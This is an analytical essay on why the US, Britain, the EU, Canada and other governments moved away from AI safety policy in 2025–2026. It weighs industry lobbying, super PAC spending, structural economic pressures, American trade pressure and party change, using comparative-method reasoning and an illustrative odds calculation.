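The big increase in AI lobbying in Washington came before Trump returned to office. More than 500 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in the first half of 2025, about as many as in the first half of 2024 and almost double the number in 2023, according to Financial Times figures in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). If industry lobbying influenced American policy, it was already intense while Biden was president and his AI order was in force.

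Individual AI companies have spent more on lobbying since then. OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). From July to September, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, declared $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record quarter for all three. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) explains that a watchdog's total was higher, at $7.5 million, because of different accounting methods. Nvidia's spending rose most steeply, from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025.

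The lobbying amounts are small for companies of this size and normal for the technology industry. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million a quarter since 2021, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

Campaign money is on another scale. Two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. The figures in this table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published just after the vote:

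| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen and other technology investors | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

Estimates of the AI industry's political money vary by source. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites an independent tracker that found $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) reported during the campaign that Leading the Future had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta planned a further $65 million for state-level contests.

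Not all of this spending was pressure against regulation. Public First wants more regulation, and by these counts it outspent its rival. Anthropic, one of the biggest lobbyists among AI developers, has supported tougher rules.

Leading the Future can't have caused the American turn either, because it launched in August 2025, seven months after Trump revoked Biden's order. At most, its money helped protect a policy that already existed.

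The results are a poor measure of influence too. Leading the Future's high success rate owes a lot to its choice of safe seats. The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, an author of New York's AI law who was running for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traced $21.3 million of the networks' $50.7 million in primary spending to his race. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Two funds linked to Leading the Future did spend $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In an exit poll that year, two-thirds of voters said AI would do more harm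 than good, and the industry's retreat from contested races under those conditions is roughly what Culpepper's theory predicts.

Some of the money also went through one party. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million during the campaign, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, also mostly on the Republican side. If firms can get what they want from either party, their power is structural, but if they need one party to win, it belongs to the partisan explanation, which already includes donors. Leading the Future, with one arm for each party, was betting that firms could work with either, though its largest donors seem to have hedged that bet by favoring Republicans.

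Even perfect lobbying records would not settle whether industry pressure drove the turn. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a declared expense does not show that any decision changed, and that a bill's appearance in a lobbying report does not reveal which side the firm took. Policy can also cause lobbying. Firms lobby more when a government is about to act, and AI lobbying in Washington nearly doubled just after Biden's order gave firms a reason to lobby. If Lindblom is right, the most effective kind of business influence requires no spending and never appears in a lobbying register.

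### What would count against each mechanism

Critics can fairly complain that "structural pressure" explains anything, since an analyst can attribute looser rules to competition and tighter ones to some stronger pressure. Reddy's account is open to this charge. It describes one feedback loop in which the race reinforces itself, another in which international rules decay, and a slower process that counters them, in which visible harm leads the public to demand oversight. Together, these mechanisms could explain a turn away from safety, a turn back, or no change. The remedy is to say in advance which outcomes each mechanism rules out.

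Growth fails as a general explanation if governments with healthy economies turned as sharply as those with weak ones. The United States is already one such case, and a few more would be enough to reject the explanation. If a government pushed AI adoption hard but kept its rules on frontier models, growth could still explain the enthusiasm for AI, but not the turn away from safety.

Governments with few AI developers to lose are the best test of whether competition drove the turn. If they turned as sharply as governments that host many developers, fear of losing firms was probably not the reason, though they might still have hoped to attract some. It would also count against competition if governments weakened rules that apply to every seller but kept rules on domestic developers, which firms can most easily escape by moving. A government that acted before its rivals does not count against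 competition, because in the original game holding back is the better choice whatever the other side does.

Industry power needs more care, because evidence against one version of the theory can be explained away by switching to the other. Culpepper's version would be undermined if governments imposed costly rules on leading developers while the public wasn't paying attention, or if developers kept winning after AI became a major public concern. In the second case, someone could switch to Lindblom's version and argue that governments still needed the investment. That is legitimate only if the governments that needed it most also gave way most. AI companies also disagree about regulation, so any policy will please some of them, and anyone who invokes industry power has to say which companies' wishes a government followed.

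The American handover is hard to explain by growth, competition or industry power, because federal policy changed on inauguration day and those pressures did not. The best defence of these explanations is that policy changed less than it seemed to. Chatham House says that Biden's AI order emphasised innovation and private investment and imposed few binding constraints on developers, so Trump revoked a policy that had already given the industry much of what it wanted. That may be right about the order's burden on firms, but it doesn't explain why Trump revoked it on his first day.

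## The case that Washington's change of party spread abroad

Party politics explains Trump's first-day revocation of Biden's order well but Labour's enthusiasm for AI badly. Growth and competition explain Labour's enthusiasm better than the revocation. The US influence explanation is meant to account for both. Republicans won the White House and changed American policy for their own reasons, which then changed what was sensible for London, Ottawa, Brussels and Tokyo. On this account, the American election was enough to move other governments without a change of party at home.

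If that is right, British policy would be a delayed effect of an American election, so Labour's record would not be evidence that governments of any party put growth ahead of safety. The foreign governments also would not count as independent cases, a difficulty known as Galton's problem.

### How the influence could travel

American influence could have worked through three channels:

- **Coercion.** Washington threatens tariffs, or makes a trade deal conditional on looser rules, and the other government gives way.
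- **Changed incentives.** Washington deregulates at home and threatens nobody, but firms now have a looser place to go, so regulating elsewhere costs more.
- **Lost leadership.** The Biden administration had organised much of the diplomacy on AI safety, and its successor stopped.

Whether American deregulation changes other governments' incentives depends on the game they are playing. In the original prisoner's dilemma it changes nothing, because each government already did better by not regulating. In the milder version, a government regulates if it is confident that others will. Trump's victory would have destroyed that confidence, so a government could have dropped its plans without changing its views or hearing from Washington. Coercion matters most for a government that would regulate even if no others did, and the EU, which already had its AI Act, is the obvious candidate.

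### What Vance asked for in Paris

Vance spoke at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He described America as the "partner of choice" for countries that wanted to use AI, and invited them to follow its model of light regulation "if it makes sense for your nations". He then turned to reports that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He warned that America "cannot and will not accept that", and called it a terrible mistake for those countries too.

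The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) presented Vance's speech as a sign of a widening three-way rift over AI. But Vance attached no penalty to his warning. He criticised two European laws by name, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online platforms handle illegal content and misinformation, and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Neither is about AI, and he never mentioned the AI Act. He did encourage distrust of safety rules in general by saying that large incumbents often ask for them to keep competitors out. Near the end he conceded that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window".

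Vance's speech came too late to explain what others did at the same summit. The day before, Macron had promised to simplify Europe's rules, and the organisers had settled the programme well before Vance arrived. Macron and the organisers may still have guessed what the new administration would want to hear.

### Tariffs and the list of trade barriers

Ten days after the speech, Trump signed a memorandum that did attach a penalty. The White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025) commits the administration to "imposing tariffs" and taking other measures where a foreign tax, fine or regulation is discriminatory or disproportionate towards American firms. Its first two instructions to officials concern digital services taxes, which countries charge on the revenue that large online companies earn there. Trump told his trade representative to decide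 whether to reopen investigations into the taxes in France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain, and to consider action against Canada's. He also wanted officials to examine whether EU or British rules led American companies to restrict speech.

In the memorandum, Trump told officials to weigh any foreign regulation that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation" of American companies. A demanding AI law could easily meet that description, although the memorandum never mentions AI. A minister drafting such a law in the spring of 2025 had good reason to wonder whether American officials would include it.

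AI law did appear in the annual report on foreign trade barriers that the Office of the United States Trade Representative, the government's trade negotiator, published on 31 March (USTR, 2025). The report is usually a dry catalogue, but Trump waved a copy when he announced his "reciprocal" tariffs days later and called it a "special book" (St. Louis, 2026, *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*).

NetChoice's *Trump’s USTR Puts America First* (2025), a post from a technology industry lobby, compares the report with the previous year's. Two EU laws were new on the list: the AI Act, listed as a compliance burden, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors. For Canada, NetChoice lists a law on streaming services and provincial rules on where firms must store data. For Britain, it lists mainly the Online Safety Act. It lists no AI rules for either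 country, and neither had a general AI law that Washington could object to.

NetChoice was delighted with all this and has an interest in making the shift look large. But Public Citizen, a consumer group that deplored the report, described it in much the same way. Its *2025 Annual USTR Report Resurrects Corporate Wishlist* (2025) also found AI laws among the report's targets and said Trump had reversed the restraint shown by Biden's officials. That supports the first link in the chain, since the change of party did change what America demanded of other governments. But the demands were mostly not about AI, and that hardly changed later. In June 2026, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, was still calling for trade retaliation against the EU. Its target was the DMA, on the ground that five of the seven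 companies the law designates are American.

### The letter about the EU's AI code

The best evidence of pressure on AI safety rules is a letter that the American mission to the EU sent in April 2025. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models but leaves the details to a code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Thirteen experts were drafting the code for the Commission. Their draft would require signatories to disclose information about their models, adopt a copyright policy and, if their models had "systemic risks", reduce those risks. This dispute was therefore about frontier AI, unlike the ones over taxes and platforms.

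The letter went to the Commission and several European governments. It said the Commission shouldn't adopt the code in its current form, according to *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025). It also called the code excessively burdensome and raised concerns about the AI Act as a whole, according to a source cited in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli). *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) quotes its complaint that several elements of the code "are not found in the AI Act". The Americans also appealed to the Commission's new interest in innovation and asked for a code that would "better enable" it. Neither Haeck nor Volpicelli and colleagues report a tariff threat, and the mission offered its technical experts to explain the objections.

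American companies had been making the same complaints for months. In February Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the code "unworkable and infeasible" and said the new administration was ready to help defend American technology companies. Kroet (2025) reported in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* that an official in the Commission's AI Office said the companies' attitude to the code did not seem to have changed with the administration. If so, Trump's election gave the industry a government that would deliver its objections, but didn't create them. The letter is evidence for both American influence and industry power, and I can't see how to tell how much each contributed.

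Washington won at most a delay of about two months and perhaps some softer wording in the code. The Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 May, but an industry lobby blamed the delay on months of argument about proposals that went beyond the Act. The drafters had already made one contested change in March, before the letter, when they took "large-scale discrimination" off the list of risks that companies must manage. By then, though, the lawmakers who had shaped the AI Act were worried about pressure from the Trump administration (Fortune, 2025). The Commission published the final code in July, in time for the Act's duties on general-purpose models to apply from 2 August (Lewis Silkin, 2025).

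### What the trade deals contained

Coercion should be visible in a trade deal, because both sides write down what they have agreed. In their August 2025 joint statement on a trade deal, the EU and the United States promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers" but named no EU technology law, according to PYMNTS. The Commission then said that changes to the DMA and the DSA had not been "on the table". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had earlier said that those two laws and the AI Act were "not part of trade negotiations from our side" (Washington Examiner's *EU tech rules off limits in Trump trade deal*).

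The US government didn't consider the matter closed, though again the AI Act was not the main dispute. In a diplomatic cable, it told embassies to build support for repealing or amending the DSA, and the law firm Steptoe still saw enforcement of the two platform laws as a threat to the trade truce.

Canada made the plainest concession of the year on 29 June, when it said it would repeal its digital services tax, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. No general trade deal followed in 2025. Britain kept its digital services tax in the deal it reached in May and agreed to keep negotiating on digital trade. The Japanese deal, announced in July, covered tariffs, cars, rice and a Japanese promise to invest $550 billion in the United States.

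Washington also signed separate technology agreements with Britain in September and Japan in October. Both promote AI but also provide for cooperation between the American institute that tests AI models and its British and Japanese counterparts. This makes it less likely that the administration had been using tariffs to end such testing.

There is little direct evidence that Washington coerced other governments on AI safety. It demanded changes to taxes and platform laws from several governments and got one clear concession, from Canada. It demanded changes to AI rules mainly from the EU, and no government is on record as giving up an AI safety rule in return for lower tariffs.

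A defender of the coercion channel can reply that successful threats leave no record. Kraus suggests that leaders who wanted to calm relations with Trump may have hesitated to push AI policies he would dislike while he was imposing tariffs worldwide and talking about annexing Canada. A government defending its steel industry has little reason to start another dispute over model testing. I think ministers quite likely reason this way, but it is very hard to check without their private papers, because a government that dropped a bill to please Washington looks the same from outside as one that never much wanted the bill.

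### Incentives and lost leadership

The other two channels can work without a threat. In the summer of 2025 CEPA, a think tank, used the phrase "the Washington effect" for the mood in Europe, where several governments wanted to slow or simplify the AI Act. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause, a Czech deputy minister wanted to give companies more time to comply, and Spain's digital minister supported streamlining but not a full rollback. In 2026 the EU agreed to delay some of the Act's rules after businesses complained that red tape hurt them against American and Asian rivals, according to a news report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

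These complaints fit the incentives channel, but some would have come up under any American president. The Swedish prime minister's stated objection was that the rules were "confusing" without common standards, which has nothing to do with Trump. European companies would also have struggled to compete under President Harris, because the United States was far ahead before Trump returned. Kraus cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the United States had roughly 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, against 15% for China.

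American deregulation could have made the difference only if it widened the gap between American rules and those elsewhere, but Biden's order had put few binding duties on developers. Expectations probably changed more than the law did. In 2023 and 2024, European and Canadian officials could still hope that Congress would pass AI legislation. After the election that hope was gone, and any government planning strict rules had to expect them to be stricter than America's for years.

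The case for lost leadership rests on how much the Biden administration had been doing. Kraus lists a declaration on military uses of AI, the international network of safety institutes, and the UN General Assembly's first major resolution on AI, which 193 countries supported. Biden and President Xi Jinping of China also agreed to limit AI's role in nuclear decisions. According to Biden's former adviser Ben Buchanan, even the G7's code of conduct, produced under Japan's presidency, was "built heavily upon" promises that American companies had made to the White House. Under Trump these efforts fizzled or lost priority. His AI Action Plan says that "too many" international bodies have pushed for burdensome regulation, and criticizes "vague" codes of conduct for promoting cultural agendas.

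Washington's change of party explains the joint declarations fairly well. G7 leaders issue statements by consensus, so a sceptical American president can keep a subject out whatever the others think. The absence of the word "safety" from the 2025 statement is therefore weak evidence of what Canada or Japan wanted. The Paris statement is harder to explain this way, since the United States refused to sign it and the 58 countries that signed still left out catastrophic harm.

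The loss of American leadership explains much less about domestic policy. Britain doesn't need American diplomacy to pass a bill on frontier AI. Britain, South Korea and France had also each hosted an international summit, showing that other governments could bring countries together without Washington leading.

### How far Kraus takes the argument

Kraus ranks the Trump administration first among the causes of the turn because of America's economic and military weight, its lead in AI, and the contrast between Biden's and Trump's diplomacy. Kraus adds that some Republicans hear "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, so the administration may distrust any talk of AI risk abroad, even when little of it concerns bias or misinformation.

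But Kraus also says that Trump "cannot singlehandedly explain" the shift, pointing to France. In late 2023, when Biden was president and the American election was a year away, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. About 18 months earlier, France had proposed extending the Act to those models.

One such case is enough to show that a government could turn without Trump. It doesn't show that Trump made no difference to the others, or even to France, which might have gone less far by 2025 under a US administration friendlier to AI safety. Kraus's two claims are compatible as long as "major cause" doesn't mean "necessary cause". The ranking is less well supported, because Kraus offers no way of measuring American influence against the other pressures, which were all rising at about the same time.

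American pressure can also backfire. Steptoe reports that distrust of Washington has led the EU to reduce its reliance on American hardware and software, and to prepare rules that favour European suppliers. A government that spends heavily on domestic AI because it no longer trusts the United States will make speeches very similar to those of a government that is copying American policy. Both are cases of American influence in a broad sense, but only the government copying Washington should be expected to turn back towards safety if Washington does.

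### What should be true if the explanation is right

Timing is the easiest part of this case to check. Foreign turns should come after the American election of November 2024. A cautious government might have hedged during the campaign, since Trump had promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order, but a turn in 2023 would be too early to fit. A turn in 2025 fits but is weak evidence, because explanations based on commercial success and competition also predict that year.

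Turns should also be larger where dependence on the United States is greater, and the relevant kind of dependence varies with the channel:

| Channel | Who should turn most | What should change | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Governments that rely on American markets or military protection | Rules that American companies complain about | Weaker threats, or new demands from Washington |
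| Changed incentives | Governments competing with the United States for AI companies and investment | Rules that raise costs for local developers | Stricter American rules |
| Lost leadership | No clear difference between allies | Joint declarations more than domestic law | Washington's return, or another organiser |

If the United States coerced other governments into changing their AI policy, the effect should be strongest in Canada, which sends about three-quarters of its goods exports there. If Canada changed its policy no more than France did, that would count against coercion as an explanation.

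Finally, if the Trump administration moved back towards safety measures, governments that had turned because of it should follow within months, while those that had turned for growth should carry on as before. The Supreme Court has since ruled Trump's reciprocal tariffs illegal, as St. Louis notes, which allows a separate test of coercion. Governments that had held back out of fear should have felt freer after the ruling, even if Washington's views on AI stayed the same. This test is imperfect because the president can still impose tariffs under other laws, including the one that ITIF wants him to use against the EU.

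## What a comparison of a few governments can prove

Britain turned away from AI safety under Labour, and Canada did so under the Liberals. There are long-established rules for working out what these cases prove, but the cases don't prove that party mattered little in Washington.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described two of them in *A System of Logic* (1843). The method of agreement compares cases that share an outcome to find what else they share. If one case has circumstances A, B and C, another has A, D and E, and the outcome occurs in both, then A is the only candidate for a common cause. The method of difference compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one. If the outcome occurs with A, B and C but not with B and C alone, then A caused it or was a necessary part of the cause.

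### Necessary for a turn, or the cause of one

A cause is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows it. One centre-left government that turned away from AI safety is enough to show that a move to the right is not necessary. Showing that it is not sufficient would require a country where the right took office and safety policy did not change, and neither Britain nor Canada is such a case.

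Neither kind of case shows what caused the American turn. Mill's main worry about the method of agreement was that one effect can have several causes, so an effect may come from a certain cause "and yet be perfectly capable of being produced without it". Concern for economic growth could have led Britain away from AI safety, while party politics did so in the United States.

Sekhon's *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) quotes Mill mocking people who forget this when they discuss politics and ask how something can have helped one country prosper "when another has prospered without" it. Mill thought they should go back and learn one of the easier physical sciences. The argument that Trump's election can't explain the American turn because Labour made a similar turn has the same form.

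Party could also make a turn more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it. Sekhon illustrates this with a dispute about revolutions. Theda Skocpol had argued that foreign military threats help to cause them. Barbara Geddes, another political scientist, checked this against Latin American history. She found seven military defeats with no revolution in the next 20 years, two revolutions without a recent defeat, and one revolution that followed a defeat, in Bolivia in 1952. Defeat was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, and Geddes counted this against Skocpol.

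Sekhon compared the rates instead. Revolution followed one defeat in eight, but even on his most cautious count it occurred in only about one in 18 of the 20-year periods without a defeat. That supports Skocpol if her claim is about probability, but only weakly, because the one-in-eight rate rests on a single case, Bolivia.

The same comparison for AI policy would need two rates: how often governments turned after a move to the right, and how often they turned without one. Of the six governments usually said to have turned, only the United States is a clear example of a move to the right, and one case is too few to establish a rate.

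### The American handover as a test of difference

The method of difference avoids the problem of several causes, so two cases can be enough. The ideal comparison would be between the United States under Trump and under Harris, but nobody can observe the second. The nearest substitute is to compare the United States at the beginning and end of January 2025, because the party in power and the policy changed that month while the shared pressures hardly did. This comparison is strong evidence that the handover caused the revocation of Biden's order.

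This comparison is weaker evidence about party itself, since the handover also brought in a particular president with his own donors and advisers. *The Comparative Method* (Collier, 1993) cites the methodologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley, who showed that comparing the periods just before and just after an event can suggest a sharp break where a longer series shows continuity. In a classic example of careful analysis, Campbell and a colleague studied the sharp drop in traffic deaths after Connecticut cracked down on speeding in the 1950s. They examined whether the crackdown really caused the drop, though the cause seemed obvious, and whether the finding would apply elsewhere. For AI policy, the longer series includes the Seoul summit of May 2024, where growth was already getting more attention.

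The January comparison also can't show what a Harris administration would have done by the end of 2025. If shared pressures were strong enough to turn most governments, they might well have turned hers. Party would then explain why the American turn came on inauguration day and took the form it did, but Harris would have adopted a similar policy a little later. People who argue about whether "party caused it" often don't notice that both of these claims can be true.

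### How different the six governments are

Comparing governments of different parties is a version of the design that Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune called "most different systems" in 1970. As Collier explains it, researchers choose countries that differ as much as possible, look for similar changes in them, and treat whatever the countries still have in common as the likely explanation. Przeworski and Teune preferred this to comparing closely matched countries, because those share so much that too many explanations remain possible.

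By this standard, the six governments are a good sample for testing the effect of party but a poor one for testing almost any other cause. They all govern rich democracies, have close ties to Washington, take part in the G7 and saw the same few AI companies grow. The comparison therefore rules out a move to the right as a necessary cause, but growth, competition, industry power and American influence remain possible causes.

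More cases of the same kind wouldn't help. Mill thought that once there are enough cases to make separate causes implausible, extra ones add nothing if they differ only in ways already known to be irrelevant. He valued a single case that lacks something all the others share above any number of cases that have it. A turn away from AI safety in a country that neither trades much with the United States nor relies on it for defence would be more useful here than a turn by another centre-left government in the G7.

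Comparing six governments on at least five explanations (party, growth, competition, industry power and American influence) runs into the problem that the political scientist Arend Lijphart called "many variables, small N". Comparisons like this have lost much of their standing. Seawright (2018) cites a finding by Alexander George and Andrew Bennett that practically all attempts at controlled comparison fail to meet the method's strict requirements. Collier is more hopeful, but only if researchers also follow each country over time, which gives them several observations per country instead of one. On that view, the order of events inside the British or French government is better evidence than the number of governments compared.

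### The governments missing from the list

Another problem is that the six governments are on the list because they turned. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explains why that matters with an example from development economics. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries had grown so fast often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and unions, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

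Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Among the East Asian countries alone, repression seemed to explain 56% of the variation in growth. In the larger sample it explained 7%, and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones, but researchers had not been looking at them. Geddes had shown that the five success stories were no evidence that repression helps growth, but she did not claim to have refuted the theory, since other factors might be hiding a real effect.

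Growth, competition and lobbying raise the same problem as labour repression. All six governments faced them, but so did any government that kept its safety policies. A fair test would start from a list that someone could have drawn up before 2025. A reasonable choice would be the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, plus the EU, because those governments had said they took the risks seriously and so had a position to retreat from. Japan, South Korea and Australia are all on that list, and a comparison that includes only Japan may give a different result from one that includes all three.

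Seawright notes that scholars have disputed this criticism and that those who write on qualitative methods no longer give it sustained attention. How much it matters here depends on the claim. One well-documented turn under a centre-left party is enough to show that a government can turn away from AI safety without moving to the right, so cases for that claim can be picked by their outcome. Showing that shared pressures caused the turns also requires evidence from places where the pressures were weak, and from places where they were strong but policy did not change.

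### Five turns or one

When two people take umbrellas, that is two pieces of evidence that it's raining if each looked out of the window, but only one if the second copied the first. This is known as Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889 in response to an anthropologist's comparison of customs in different societies. Gilardi (2012), in *Interdependence*, quotes his objection that some tribes might have got their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicates of the same original". Przeworski and Teune concluded that if countries are similar because a practice spread among them, there is only one independent observation.

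Gilardi (2012), in *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence*, points out that an explanation of why European countries adopted smoking bans has to account for the American bans that influenced them. Besides coercion and competition, which the US influence explanation mostly relies on, he lists learning, where a government sees how a policy worked elsewhere, and emulation, where it adopts a policy because doing so has become normal. Neither learning nor emulation requires US pressure, so once France had decided to hold a summit about action and opportunity, other governments could adopt that language simply because it had become common.

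Competition also complicates the structural explanation. In the milder version of the regulation game, a government regulates if it expects others to, so the turns away from AI safety would be linked even if the structural explanation were right and Trump had lost. Concern about growth doesn't create this link, since a British minister who worries about productivity would do so whatever Tokyo decided. *Globalization as ‘Galton's Problem’* (2006) argues similarly that most studies of welfare states look for the effects of globalization inside each country separately, although globalization is itself a form of diffusion.

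Similar policies therefore do not show which mechanism produced them. Gilardi cites a study of 24 OECD countries whose environmental policies became much more alike, mainly through international harmonisation and communication across borders. There was no evidence that competition between regulators played a similar role. AI firms may relocate more easily than the industries in that study, but the result is a reason not to assume that governments which loosen their rules at the same time are competing with each other.

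### An illustrative calculation

Nobody has measured the probabilities below, but they illustrate how much Galton's problem matters. Suppose a government that has had no rightward change of party turns away from AI safety with probability 0.8 if shared pressures are at work, and with probability 0.3, for reasons of its own, if they are not. A single turn is then 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as likely with shared pressures as without them.

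If five governments decide independently, the probabilities multiply. The chance that all five turn is 0.8⁵, about 0.33, with shared pressures and 0.3⁵, about 0.0024, without them, so the five turns favour shared pressures by about 135 to 1. But if the five acted as a single bloc, their turns count as one event, which favours shared pressures by only about 2.7 to 1. Someone who began 50% confident in shared pressures should end up more than 99% confident if the governments decided independently, and about 73% confident if they acted as a bloc.

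Governments that did not turn away from AI safety are evidence against shared pressures. With these numbers, a government has a 0.2 probability of not turning under shared pressures and a 0.7 probability without them, so each such government divides the odds of shared pressures by 3.5.

| Illustrative evidence | Odds for shared pressures |
|---|---|
| Five independent turns | About 135 to 1 |
| Five turns that were really one | About 2.7 to 1 |
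| Four independent turns and one government that did not turn | About 14 to 1 |
| Five independent turns and two governments that did not turn | About 11 to 1 |
| Five independent turns and four governments that did not turn | About 0.9 to 1 |

Four governments that held firm would be enough to cancel the evidence from the five turns, so it matters a great deal whether anyone looked for them. The four-and-one row shows how much the odds depend on the definition of a turn. The European Commission's leaders changed their language in 2025 while the AI Act stayed in force, so whether the Commission turned depends on whether we judge by language or by law. Counting it as having held firm cuts the odds by a factor of more than nine. Mill's methods can't handle this kind of uncertainty because, as Sekhon notes, they work only if every case is classified correctly.

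The odds also depend on the starting guesses. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.3, five independent turns favour shared pressures by less than 8 to 1.

Suppose American influence would also have turned each government away from AI safety with probability 0.8. Each turn is then as likely under American influence as under structural pressure, so it doesn't change the odds between them, and neither would fifty more like it. The same holds for any other probability the two explanations share. Telling them apart requires observations that are more likely under one than the other.

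### Observations that can separate the explanations

Four kinds of evidence do better than a count of governments:

| | Turns before November 2024 | Governments that did not turn | American states | Later changes under the same party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partisan explanation** | Only where another party had recently taken office | Mostly those with no change of party or, in the left-right version, no move to the right | Democratic states regulate AI more than Republican ones | Rare |
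| **Structural explanation** | Possible wherever the pressures were already strong | Those with healthy growth and little AI investment to lose or attract | Little difference between the parties; states with the most AI investment at stake regulate least | Policy moves when the pressures do |
| **US influence explanation** | None, apart from some hedging during the campaign | Those that depend least on American markets, investment or protection | No prediction, since it concerns foreign governments | Other governments move after Washington does |

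Dates are the easiest of these to check. An early turn counts against American influence, but a turn in 2025 is compatible with all three explanations.

A government that did not turn away from AI safety is informative only if it was under the pressure in question. A country with a booming economy and no AI companies could keep its safety policy even if the structural explanation were correct. The useful cases are governments that were short of growth and eager for investment but still didn't turn, or governments that depended heavily on the US but ignored its pressure.

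The American states come closest to the method of difference. They share a federal government, a language and a national market, but differ in which party governs. They still aren't a controlled experiment, because northern and southern states, Sekhon's example, differ in many ways at once, and because states copy one another's bills, so Galton's problem applies here too. California is especially useful because Democrats control it and many of the leading AI developers have their headquarters there. The partisan explanation predicts strict rules there, while the industry-power version of the structural explanation predicts lenient ones.

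Later policy changes under the same party test the partisan explanation most directly. But a return to safety measures under Trump would not show which pressure led to the 2025 turn, since a frightening incident could make a government restore those measures whatever its reason for dropping them. The order of events matters most for testing the US influence explanation. If the UK or the EU moved back towards safety before the US did, it was not simply following the US.

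## Did centre-left governments turn too? Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada should be the hardest cases for the partisan explanation, because Britain's change of party in July 2024 was to the left and Canada kept the Liberals in office when it changed prime minister in March 2025. But neither government repealed any rules on frontier AI, so it is less clear than their speeches suggest that they turned away from AI safety at all.

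### What Labour inherited

Conservative AI policy initially focused on growth rather than safety. In a March 2023 white paper, ministers planned to leave the uses of AI to existing regulators and considered it "premature" to regulate the large models behind chatbots. They also gave £100 million to a taskforce to build up British AI capabilities and spread their use. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) that in May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to discuss existential risk, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one the next month. His government redirected the taskforce towards safety, and by November it had become the AI Safety Institute.

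Sunak never regulated the developers, though. He said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but also that Britain would not "rush to regulate". In February 2024 his government conceded that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable models, but it did not propose any. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, had already called Sunak an "inaction man" and demanded binding requirements.

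The Conservatives therefore left behind an institute and a series of summits, but no law on frontier AI for Labour to repeal. On legislation, Labour could retreat only from its own promises.

### From the manifesto to the Action Plan

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The left-right version of partisan theory predicts this kind of promise from the more left-wing party. But ministers softened it within weeks of winning. In the King's Speech, which lists the laws a government plans to pass, they promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, calls this wording somewhat more tentative.

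Ministers moved faster on growth. Also in July 2024, they asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Sunak, to work out how AI could benefit the economy and public services. In October they opened a Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up approval of new products. In January 2025 they replaced the head of the competition regulator because they thought its plans for promoting growth were inadequate.

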